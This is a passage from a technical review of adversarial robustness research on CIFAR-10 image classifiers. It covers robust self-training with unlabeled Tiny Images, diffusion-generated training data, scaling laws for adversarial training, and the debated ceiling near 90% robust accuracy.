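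CutMix makes the training task harder, so it suits larger networks. On the WRN-34-10 in the table, adding it to weight averaging raised peak robust accuracy by another 2.5 points, though robust accuracy still fell by 1.5 points by the end of training. On the ResNet-18, it almost eliminated this fall, but the peak was slightly lower than with averaging alone, and clean accuracy dropped by more than three points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to underfitting.

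Their own method, ReBAT, also keeps an averaged copy, but penalizes the current network when its predictions differ from the copy's. It also lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor, so that the trainer gains less advantage over the attacker. A variant that strengthens the training attack after the learning rate drops raised the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy by only another 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

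With ReBAT and CutMix together, longer training improves robustness again. Extending a ResNet-18's training from 200 to 500 epochs raised its final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%. With only weight averaging and CutMix, the same extension raised it from 49.59% to 49.70%.

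## How do unlabeled images raise both robust and clean accuracy?

Of the remedies for overfitting that Rice and colleagues compared, only adding 500,000 images clearly improved on the robust accuracy of early stopping, and it also lowered clean error. Carmon and colleagues had collected those images, which nobody had labelled by hand, in 2019 and had found that they raised both robust and clean accuracy. The idea that unlabeled images might help came from a 2018 theoretical result, which suggested that robustness fails to carry over to new images because 50,000 examples are too few.

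### A model in which robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of test images. To find out whether a shortage of data could cause such a gap, they turned to a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. An example is a list of d numbers and belongs to class +1 or class −1:

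x = y · μ + noise

Here y is the class, μ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, and the noise is drawn separately for each number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An attacker may change each of an input's d numbers by up to ε, as under the l-infinity limit for images.

A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total as its prediction. The best weights are μ, so learning means estimating μ. The simplest way is to average y · x over the labelled examples. The noise gradually cancels out as more examples are included.

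Carmon and colleagues restated the model in terms of n₀, a number of labelled examples sufficient for modest clean accuracy. Suppose that ε is 0.4, d is 10 billion and n₀ is 100. Then σ is 1,000, while the entries of μ have a typical size of 1. A single number in an input carries almost no information about the class, but all ten billion together carry a great deal. With μ as the weights, the average total for each class lies 100 standard deviations from the decision boundary. An attacker can move the total by at most 40 standard deviations, so the ideal classifier is practically never wrong, with or without an attack.

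With weights estimated from 100 labelled examples, the average total is only one standard deviation from the boundary, which gives a clean error of about 16%. That is good enough for ordinary classification, but the attacker can still move the total by about 32 standard deviations, so robust accuracy is practically zero.

The table shows how many examples the theorems require.

| Training data | General formula | In this example | Guarantee |
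|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | n₀ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 ln d) | about 870 | With this many or fewer, every method has an average robust error of practically 50% or more |
| Labelled examples only | 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) | 640,000 | Simple averaging has a robust error of at most 0.1% |
| n₀ labelled examples plus unlabeled ones | 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) | 100 labelled, about 46 million unlabeled | Self-training has a robust error of at most 0.1% |

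Schmidt and colleagues' lower limit holds for any learning method, however much computation it uses. After 870 examples, even the best possible estimate of each entry of μ is smaller than 0.4. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from an example, and no method that has learned from only those 870 examples can then tell the two classes apart.

The last row is a theorem by Carmon and colleagues. Their learner averages the 100 labeled examples to get a rough classifier, which it uses to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabeled example. It then averages the unlabeled examples, using the pseudo-labels in place of y. A wrong pseudo-label contributes −μ to the average instead of μ. If 16% of them are wrong, the signal shrinks to 68% but keeps its direction, and the noise cancels out as before. The additional examples that robustness requires can therefore all be unlabeled.

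The figure of 46 million exaggerates how many unlabeled examples are needed, because the proof's constants are loose. The proof allows for five twelfths of the pseudo-labels being wrong, far more than 16%. Putting the example's numbers directly into the formula for robust error gives a requirement of about 230,000 labelled examples or 490,000 unlabeled ones, a ratio of about two rather than 72. The guarantees for averaging and self-training also require the dimension d to be large enough that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds an unspecified constant. That expression equals 1,600 here, which is probably sufficient.

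Two other groups reached similar results at about the same time. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that self-training can succeed with one labeled example and a number of unlabeled examples proportional to ε²√d. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, used a learner that finds the direction in which the unlabeled examples vary most, then uses one labeled example to determine which end belongs to class +1. Their guarantee requires a number of unlabeled examples proportional to d instead of √d, which is far more in high dimensions.

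### How much the model explains

How many more examples robust learning needs than ordinary learning depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input value is +1 or −1. A classifier can undo any attack smaller than 1 by rounding each value back, so robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in this model. A similar rounding layer helped on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

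Their experiments on real images fit the idea that robustness needs more data. They trained networks on subsets of the training data of different sizes and found that reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

Zhai and colleagues gave a reason why unlabeled images might help that doesn't depend on the Gaussian model. Their bound on robust error, which resembles the TRADES split, adds clean error to the share of images on which an attack can change the classifier's answer. Measuring that share requires no labels, so a trainer can use unlabeled images to reduce it.

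In the Gaussian model, clean and robust accuracy don't conflict, because any linear classifier with high enough clean accuracy is also robust. The model can therefore explain why more data would raise both, but not why robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Raghunathan and colleagues later developed a separate theory of self-training to address that question.

### Robust self-training on CIFAR-10

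Carmon and colleagues adapted the two-stage learner to real images and called the method *robust self-training*. They took the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, gathered by entering words into image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection. The method has three steps.

1. **Selecting images.** Most of Tiny Images shows none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and the search words are a poor guide to what a picture shows. Carmon's group trained a WRN-28-10 to sort images into eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. Its training set combined CIFAR-10 with a million random Tiny Images whose search words don't occur in CIFAR-10. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 images that this network assigned to it most confidently.
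2. **Labelling them.** Another WRN-28-10, which had ordinary training on CIFAR-10 alone and a clean accuracy of 96.0%, assigned the pseudo-labels. This network had no robustness and didn't need any, because it only had to classify unaltered images.
3. **Training robustly.** A third WRN-28-10 learned from the real and the pseudo-labelled images with the TRADES loss, with β at 6. Each batch held 128 images of each kind. Over 39,000 updates the network saw each CIFAR-10 image about 100 times and each added image about ten times, so a hand-labelled image had ten times the influence of a pseudo-labelled one.

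Many of the supposed frogs and deer among the added images are something else, although the group estimated that 90–95% of the added images were relevant. They chose not to refine the selection further, partly because other people's unlabeled data would also contain irrelevant images.

The table compares the result with other training methods. The robust accuracies are for perturbations of 8/255 under the study's strongest PGD attack, which used 40 steps and five restarts, with settings tuned against the self-trained network.

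| Training method | Architecture | Added images | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, public model | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, repeated with early stopping | WRN-28-10 | none | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| TRADES penalty on added images, no pseudo-labels | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

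Robust self-training beat the public TRADES model by 7.1 points in robust accuracy and 4.8 points in clean accuracy, with a smaller network. Both of its accuracies varied by only about 0.1 points across three training runs. The gain in robust accuracy was still 6.5 points under AutoAttack, a stronger test.

The same images added only 0.4 points to the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. The Gaussian model would suggest such a small gain, because ordinary training already has nearly enough data while robust training does not. Ordinary self-training gave no robustness, so the added images improve robustness only when used with adversarial training.

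Larger networks benefit as well. RobustBench lists two WRN-70-16 networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), one trained with extra real images and one without. The network trained with extra images has higher clean accuracy (91.10% vs. 85.29%) and higher robust accuracy (65.87% vs. 57.14%).

Carmon and colleagues also tested the added images with *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. A theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result, except with a small, known probability of error. This guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. They trained these networks with random noise in place of PGD. At a limit of 2/255, much smaller than the usual 8/255, the added images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean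 accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

### Less overfitting

When Carmon and colleagues trained a network with the settings of their self-trained model but without the added images, it reached a PGD accuracy of only 50.8%, because robust accuracy fell late in training. Rice and colleagues later named this decline robust overfitting. Training with the settings published with TRADES gave somewhat better results but led to the same decline. Choosing the best checkpoint on held-out images gave the 54.1% in the table.

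The self-trained network showed no such decline, so the fairest way to estimate what the added images contributed is to compare it with the early-stopped network of the same architecture. It was 8.4 points higher in robust accuracy and 5.2 points higher in clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 11.7 points higher than the overfitted network's, but early stopping provides some of that gain without any new data.

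The added images may prevent overfitting partly because the network sees each one only about ten times and so has little chance to memorise it. Checkpoint selection can still be necessary, since Rice and colleagues' run with the same images was unstable in its late epochs.

In these tests, stronger augmentation of the original images did not match the benefit of adding unlabeled images. Cutout brought PGD accuracy to 51.2%. AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations that works very well in ordinary training, reached only 47.4% and overfitted as much as the baseline. Neither run used early stopping, so both figures understate what augmentation can do.

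### Where the clean accuracy comes from

The gain in clean accuracy seems to come from the pseudo-labels. The network in the third row of the table used the added images only in the TRADES penalty, which needs no label. Compared with early-stopped TRADES on the same architecture, it gained 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. With pseudo-labels on the same images, both accuracies rose by more than five points.

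One of two possible reasons Carmon and colleagues offered is that the pseudo-labels come from a network with 96% clean accuracy, so they are fairly reliable. Labels from the robust network's own predictions would be less accurate, because its clean accuracy never gets that high.

Experiments by Zhai and colleagues support the same conclusion. They kept the labels of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, removed the other 40,000 labels, and treated the robust network's current prediction for each unlabeled image as its correct class. Accuracy under seven-step PGD rose from 37.48% to 42.48%, compared with 49.99% for a network that had all 50,000 labels. Clean accuracy hardly changed, from 73.79% to 73.35%. When they used one attack step instead of seven, clean accuracy rose to 78.64%, but robust accuracy fell to 2.27%.

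Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, gave each unlabeled image a soft label, weighted according to an adversarial loss. This also improved robustness on datasets from which they had removed some labels. Neither they nor Zhai's group added new images to the full CIFAR-10 training set, so their results don't show how much unlabeled data can improve on the best fully labeled training.

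Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error. In the RobustBench figures, Carmon's network has 4.8 points less clean error than the TRADES network and 1.7 points less boundary error. About three quarters of its advantage under AutoAttack therefore corresponds to lower clean error, even though the images were added to improve robustness.

### How many images, and how good must the labels be?

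Carmon and colleagues varied the amount and quality of the extra data. Adding 100,000 images raised robust accuracy about half as much as adding 500,000, so further images bring diminishing returns. With only 40,000, the network was less robust than the public TRADES model. They suspected that their training settings didn't suit such a small set. Because they hadn't tuned the settings for each size, they warned against extrapolating from these results. They also couldn't easily test larger sets, because Tiny Images doesn't contain many more than 500,000 relevant pictures.

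Irrelevant images reduce the benefit but don't reverse it. In a test with a smaller network, WRN-40-2, part of the set of 500,000 selected images was replaced with random ones from Tiny Images. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when only half the images came from the selected set, and the gain was close to the full one when 80% did. Using only random images didn't help much, but it did no harm. The theory predicts a steeper penalty. In the Gaussian model, self-training needs four times as many unlabeled examples in total if only half of them carry any signal.

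Few hand-made labels are necessary. In another test, the group kept only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, trained the labelling network on those, and treated all other images as unlabeled. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of TRADES with all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was only about two points lower. These counts somewhat understate the labels required, because the network that selected the 500,000 images was trained on the full labelled training set.

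SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, which allowed a direct comparison between pseudo-labels and true ones. The table gives results for a WRN-16-8 under a tuned PGD attack at 4/255.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

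Replacing the pseudo-labels with true labels raised robust and clean accuracy by only 0.4 points each. This was an easy case for pseudo-labels, since only 1.6% of them were wrong and every extra image showed a house number.

Uesato and colleagues tested much worse labels on CIFAR-10, varying the labelling network's error rate from 7% to 48% by changing how many images it was trained on. Robust accuracy stayed nearly level up to an error rate of 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabeled images. Ordinary training was far more sensitive, with clean accuracy falling about 0.78 points for each additional percentage point of wrong pseudo-labels.

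They concluded that wrong labels do little harm to robustness because unlabeled images mainly teach a network to keep its predictions stable under attack. This doesn't fully explain the results of Carmon's group, where the pseudo-labels were good and much of the improvement was in clean accuracy.

### A second test with Tiny Images

*Unsupervised adversarial training*, from Uesato and colleagues, is similar to robust self-training. Its most successful version trains on the worst-case loss for each pseudo-label and adds a TRADES-style penalty. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabeled ones, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack. Training on the 4,000 labeled images alone gave 32.5%, and training with true labels for all 36,000 gave 55.5%. The unlabeled images thus provided about 94% of the gain that labeled ones would have. When the 32,000 images came from Tiny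 Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 48.6%, still a large improvement over 32.5%.

The results were less clear when they added Tiny Images to the full labelled training set. They tested these networks with the same 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, using 200 steps and 20 restarts per class.

| Network | Added images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
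|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 layers | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| Uesato, 34 layers | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| Uesato, 34 layers | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| Uesato, 34 layers | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| Uesato, 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

The 34-layer network trained with 200,000 added images beat TRADES by five points under the weaker attack but by only 0.8 points under the stronger one. The 106-layer network did much better, but it was not compared with an equally deep network trained without the added images, so some of its 3.7-point lead over TRADES may come from depth. These figures alone would be weak evidence for unlabeled images. The results of Carmon and colleagues are better evidence because they include a baseline with the same architecture, and their lead over TRADES shrank only slightly under AutoAttack.

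Increasing the number of images from 200,000 to 500,000 made Uesato's network worse on every measure and lowered its clean accuracy by 7.5 points. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to a larger share of images from outside the ten classes. They had kept only pictures whose search words matched a CIFAR-10 class, then ranked them with an ordinary ten-class network. About a million of the matching pictures came from searches for dogs and only about 50,000 from searches for deer or frogs, so some classes had too few suitable images and the group had to duplicate some.

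Carmon's group used 500,000 images without this problem. The network that selected those images had an eleventh class for irrelevant pictures, which may have helped. But the two groups also used different losses, batch sizes and network widths, and nobody has isolated the cause.

On RobustBench, Uesato's 106-layer network has 86.46% clean accuracy and 56.03% AutoAttack accuracy, while Carmon's has 89.69% and 59.53%. (The leaderboard lists Uesato's network as a WRN-28-10, but the clean accuracy matches that of the 106-layer network.) Their boundary errors are almost the same, at 30.4% and 30.2%, so Carmon's 3.5-point lead in AutoAttack accuracy corresponds almost entirely to higher clean accuracy.

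### Overlap with the test set and the withdrawal of Tiny Images

CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, so the larger collection also contains the CIFAR-10 test images and near-copies of them. Training on these would inflate a network's test accuracy. In the first version of their study, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, and robust accuracy was about 0.5 to 2 points higher than after they also removed near-duplicates. That difference is larger than the gap between many competing training methods.

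For the final version they compared images by GIST descriptors, which summarise the overall layout of a picture, and removed about a million that were too close to a test image. They then inspected random samples of the closest remaining matches by eye. Carmon and colleagues compared pixels instead and removed every picture within an l2 distance of 2000/255, or about 7.8, of any test image, which left 65.8 million of the 79.3 million pictures. A pixel comparison can miss shifted or cropped copies, but their threshold was cautious, since it discarded a sixth of the collection.

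Carmon's group also used the test images to choose which checkpoint of the selection network to keep. This choice could only affect which pictures entered the added set, so it probably had little effect on the final accuracy. The SVHN results, which don't involve Tiny Images, also make it unlikely that leaked test images explain the main finding.

Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman, who made Tiny Images, withdrew it in June 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that its labels included racist and sexist slurs and that some of its pictures were offensive. The labels came automatically from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman said the pictures were too numerous and too small to check reliably by hand, and asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. CIFAR-10 remained in use. Some robust networks published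 after the withdrawal still relied on pictures from Tiny Images, including the WRN-70-16 with extra real images, but most of the highest entries on RobustBench now use generated images instead.

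## How far do generated images and larger models go?

After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers turned to generated images, which they can produce in any quantity. They usually use a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

Researchers trained these diffusion models on CIFAR-10's own training images, so RobustBench doesn't count the generated images as extra data. The generated images add no new photographs, but they give the classifier far more distinct pictures to train on.

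### From collected to generated images

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained two WRN-70-16 networks, one with collected images. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues added a million images generated by DDPM, an early diffusion model, and Gowal's group added 100 million. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with a newer model, EDM. The table gives each network's best known robust accuracy at 8/255, as listed on RobustBench.

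| Network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020, WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2% |
| Gowal 2020, WRN-70-16 | collected | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-106-16 | 1 million, DDPM | 88.50% | 64.58% | 23.9% |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-70-16 | 100 million, DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6% |
| Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6% |

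By 2021, models trained with generated images had matched the robust accuracy of those trained with collected images, but their clean accuracy was more than two points lower. Rebuffi's group also trained a WRN-70-16 with each kind of image. It reached 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy with collected images, and 88.54% and 64.20% with a million generated ones.

EDM images closed that gap. Wang's network scores 4.5 points higher than Gowal's 2021 network in clean accuracy and 4.6 points higher in robust accuracy, with about the same boundary error. Almost all of the robustness gain therefore corresponds to images that the older network misclassified even without an attack.

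### Why better diffusion models helped

Wang and colleagues kept Rebuffi's training procedure almost unchanged. They used the TRADES loss with β = 5 and averaged the weights. With a million generated images, 30% of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and the rest from EDM. With more than a million, the CIFAR-10 share was 20%. An epoch was still 50,000 images, however much generated data they used.

A comparison on the smaller WRN-28-10 separates the effect of the image generator from that of training scale. With a million DDPM images, Rebuffi's network reached 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. With a million EDM images and the same batch size and number of epochs, Wang's reached 91.43% and 63.96%. Using 20 million EDM images, larger batches and three times as many epochs raised these to 92.44% and 67.31%. The switch to EDM thus accounted for about half of the total gain in robust accuracy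 and four fifths of the gain in clean accuracy.

Wang and colleagues attributed the improvement to image quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. It was 3.28 for the DDPM images and 1.82 for the best EDM ones, although people can't tell the two sets apart by eye. To test this explanation directly, the group generated sets of a million images, each with a different number of denoising steps, and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set.

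| How EDM made the images | FID | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class given, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class given, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class given, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Class given, 40 steps | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| No class given, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Very poor generated images help clearly less than better ones, but even images with an FID of 35.54 beat training on CIFAR-10 alone, which gave 54.37% robust accuracy. Below an FID of about 2.5, image quality makes little difference. Five repeated runs of the 20-step setting had a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy and 0.15 in clean accuracy.

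The last row suggests that labels account for part of the improvement. When EDM generates an image for a specified class, the image already has a label. Otherwise, a classifier has to assign one, as with the DDPM images. The images generated without a specified class had a better FID than the 10-step images generated with one, but training on them gave 1.2 points less clean accuracy and 0.4 points less robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues similarly found that the gain in clean accuracy from collected images depended on good pseudo-labels.

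Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps. During adversarial training, they penalised a classifier when its representation of an attacked image differed from the diffusion model's representation of the same picture. Without generated images, this raised a WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. The penalty slowed training by only about 4%. It still raised a WRN-28-10's clean accuracy by 0.7 points and its robust accuracy by 0.6 points when training included 20 million generated images, so the diffusion model evidently contains useful information that the classifier doesn't fully get from those images.

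### More images and longer training

Generated images also stop robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images and compared AutoAttack accuracy at the best and last epochs.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
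| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The drop in robust accuracy late in training disappears with about 500,000 generated images. Beyond a million, more images add little unless training also runs for longer. With 20 million images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, increasing it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

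Some of the older remedies no longer help in this setting. With a million generated images, CutMix lowered AutoAttack accuracy by half a point, and none of the four other augmentation methods tested raised it. Raising β above 5 lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Larger networks, more images and longer training all take computation, so anyone with a fixed computing budget has to divide it among them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) looked for the best division by fitting *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data.

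They followed Wang's recipe in more than 200 training runs. The networks were eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights. The data consisted of 5 to 100 million generated images in seven grades of quality, from an FID of 35.54 down to 1.65. For these runs they left out CIFAR-10's own images and showed each generated image only once, with rare exceptions, so that the fit would measure the value of a new image. Their main formula can be written as

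L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

with B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

where L is the TRADES loss on the test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Poorer images increase E and decrease B, so the loss levels off at a higher value and additional images do less to reduce it.

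The formula also predicted the losses well for two grades of image that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It underestimated the losses of small networks trained on very many good images, and the group excluded those runs.

Training computation is proportional to the number of weights (N) times the number of images (D), so the formula gives the best network size for any amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best choice is about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. For the same increase, a separate fit to results with the poorest images gave 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as many images.

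By this standard, Wang's WRN-70-16 was too large for its compute budget and was trained on too few images. Bartoldson's group used the same amount of computation to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy, the latter 0.9 points higher than Wang's network. The exact size isn't critical, because halving the recommended number of weights requires only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. The smaller network also takes less computation to run.

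### The best model

With a larger budget, the group trained a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights. It reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 3.0 points higher than that of Wang's network, but its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points higher, so most of the robustness gain came from lower boundary error, which fell to 20.0%.

The paper gives the size of the training set as 500 million samples, while RobustBench lists 300 million generated images. Both are right, because the paper's figure includes CIFAR-10 images and counts an image each time it is used. The group generated 100 million images with each of three diffusion models and used one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. At that ratio, the network saw each CIFAR-10 image about 1,250 times and each generated image about one and a half times.

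Another network had higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than Wang's without training on any real CIFAR-10 images. It trained on 300 million generated images, each seen once, and reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% AutoAttack accuracy.

### How much would more computation add?

The WRN-94-16 took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson's formula implies that using ten times as many operations, with the best existing generated images, would add roughly two and a half points of robust accuracy.

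Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, also found that more computation improves robustness only slightly. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with and without a million DDPM images. For the best network at each level of computation, AutoAttack accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 74% to 75.7%.

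Their law leaves out image quality, so it underestimates progress in general. Taken literally, it implies that going from Rebuffi's 60.73% to the 63.96% that Wang's group reached by changing the images would take nearly 200 times the computation, though this multiple is very approximate because the exponent is rounded to one digit. Debenedetti and colleagues did find that training on generated images was among the best predictors of a network's robustness, along with its size and the choice of loss.

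Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, offer more direct evidence that data is the bottleneck. They trained networks whose output can never change by more than the input does, which gives a guaranteed robust accuracy. They used subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about five points of guaranteed accuracy at an l2 limit of 36/255 (about 0.14). More computation on the same data helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. The networks had enough capacity, since they could fit the 50,000 training images almost perfectly even at much larger limits. The five-point figure can't be applied to the usual test, because the l2 limit is small and the networks are unusual, but the pattern fits the results with generated images.

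### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much anyone spends. The figure comes from E in their formula. A perfect set of generated images would have an FID of 0, which gives an E of 0.48. To convert losses to accuracies, they fitted a straight line to their trained networks:

accuracy = 125.75% − 74.96% × L

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8%. For the best images they had, with an FID of 1.65, E is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. They estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

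This is a long extrapolation. The best network in the study had a robust accuracy of about 74%, and nobody has tested whether the straight line holds far above that. The ceiling also depends on the formula. A second fit, which treats image quality differently, gives an E of 0.52 and so a ceiling of about 87%. A third fit, a plain power law with no floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations for one set of images, which is below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for the same images. All three fits describe the existing networks well, so we can't tell from those networks whether there is a ceiling. The evidence that progress is slow is much stronger than the evidence that it stops at 90%.

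### The human study

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent support for the ceiling by testing whether people could still recognise the attacked images. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 each sorted the attacked versions of these images into the ten classes and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

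On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images that the model got wrong, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If people would also have recognised all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The group counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most raters gave the same wrong label as the model. The rest were too ambiguous to identify. Attacks during training can also produce invalid images. In one example, ten steps of PGD turned an image of a horse into one that could pass for a dog, while the label remained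 "horse".

The examples are good evidence that a change of 8/255 can sometimes erase the class of such a small picture, which undermines the usual assumption that an attack within the limit never changes the right answer. The study is much weaker as an estimate of how often this happens. Three colleagues who know the dataset are a small and unrepresentative panel, and GPT-4's vote could decide whether an image counted as valid. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, which would put the ceiling at 92.7%, not 90%.

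The attack did not cause all of the human errors either. The paper describes human accuracy on the attacked images as 25% lower than on the unaltered ones, which puts accuracy on the unaltered images between 85% and 89%. People therefore mislabelled about 300 to 400 of these images without any attack, which accounts for three or four points of the 9.5-point shortfall. The model had also misclassified 632 of the 2,629 images before the attack.

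Other biases make the human limit look too high. The attacks targeted the model, and attacks aimed at people might fool them more often. The raters also never saw the 7,371 images that the model got right, some of which may have become unrecognisable to people. But human failure on an image doesn't prove that a classifier must fail, because the image may still contain traces of its original class that people can't see. The close agreement between 90.46% and 89.8% could easily be a coincidence.

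Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid images only among the model's failures, so removing those images could only raise the score. To make the correction fair, raters would need to check every attacked image, and attacks on another network would produce different images.

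### The current record

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the WRN-94-16 first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, the list had no entries from after 2024, so it may be missing newer models.

The main alternative to the WRN-94-16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% robust accuracy at the same limit, 1.3 points above the WRN-94-16. But Huang and colleagues list one of Wu and Song's transformers, trained with 50 million generated images, at 94.35% clean and 71.31% AutoAttack accuracy. The 74.97% figure must come from a different network or a different test, and it shouldn't replace the leaderboard's figure without an AutoAttack result under the same conditions. Huang's own method raised this type of transformer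 to 95.13% clean and 72.03% AutoAttack accuracy, which is 1.5 points higher than the WRN-94-16 in clean accuracy and 1.7 points lower in robust accuracy.

Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, added a new final layer to the WRN-94-16 and reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The evaluation used only a quarter of the test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and no FAB attack. The new layer also masks gradients, so Wang had to attack it through substitute models, and a better attack might well reduce the robust accuracy. The WRN-94-16's 73.71% is therefore still the best-supported record, though perhaps no longer the highest robust accuracy reached.

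## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

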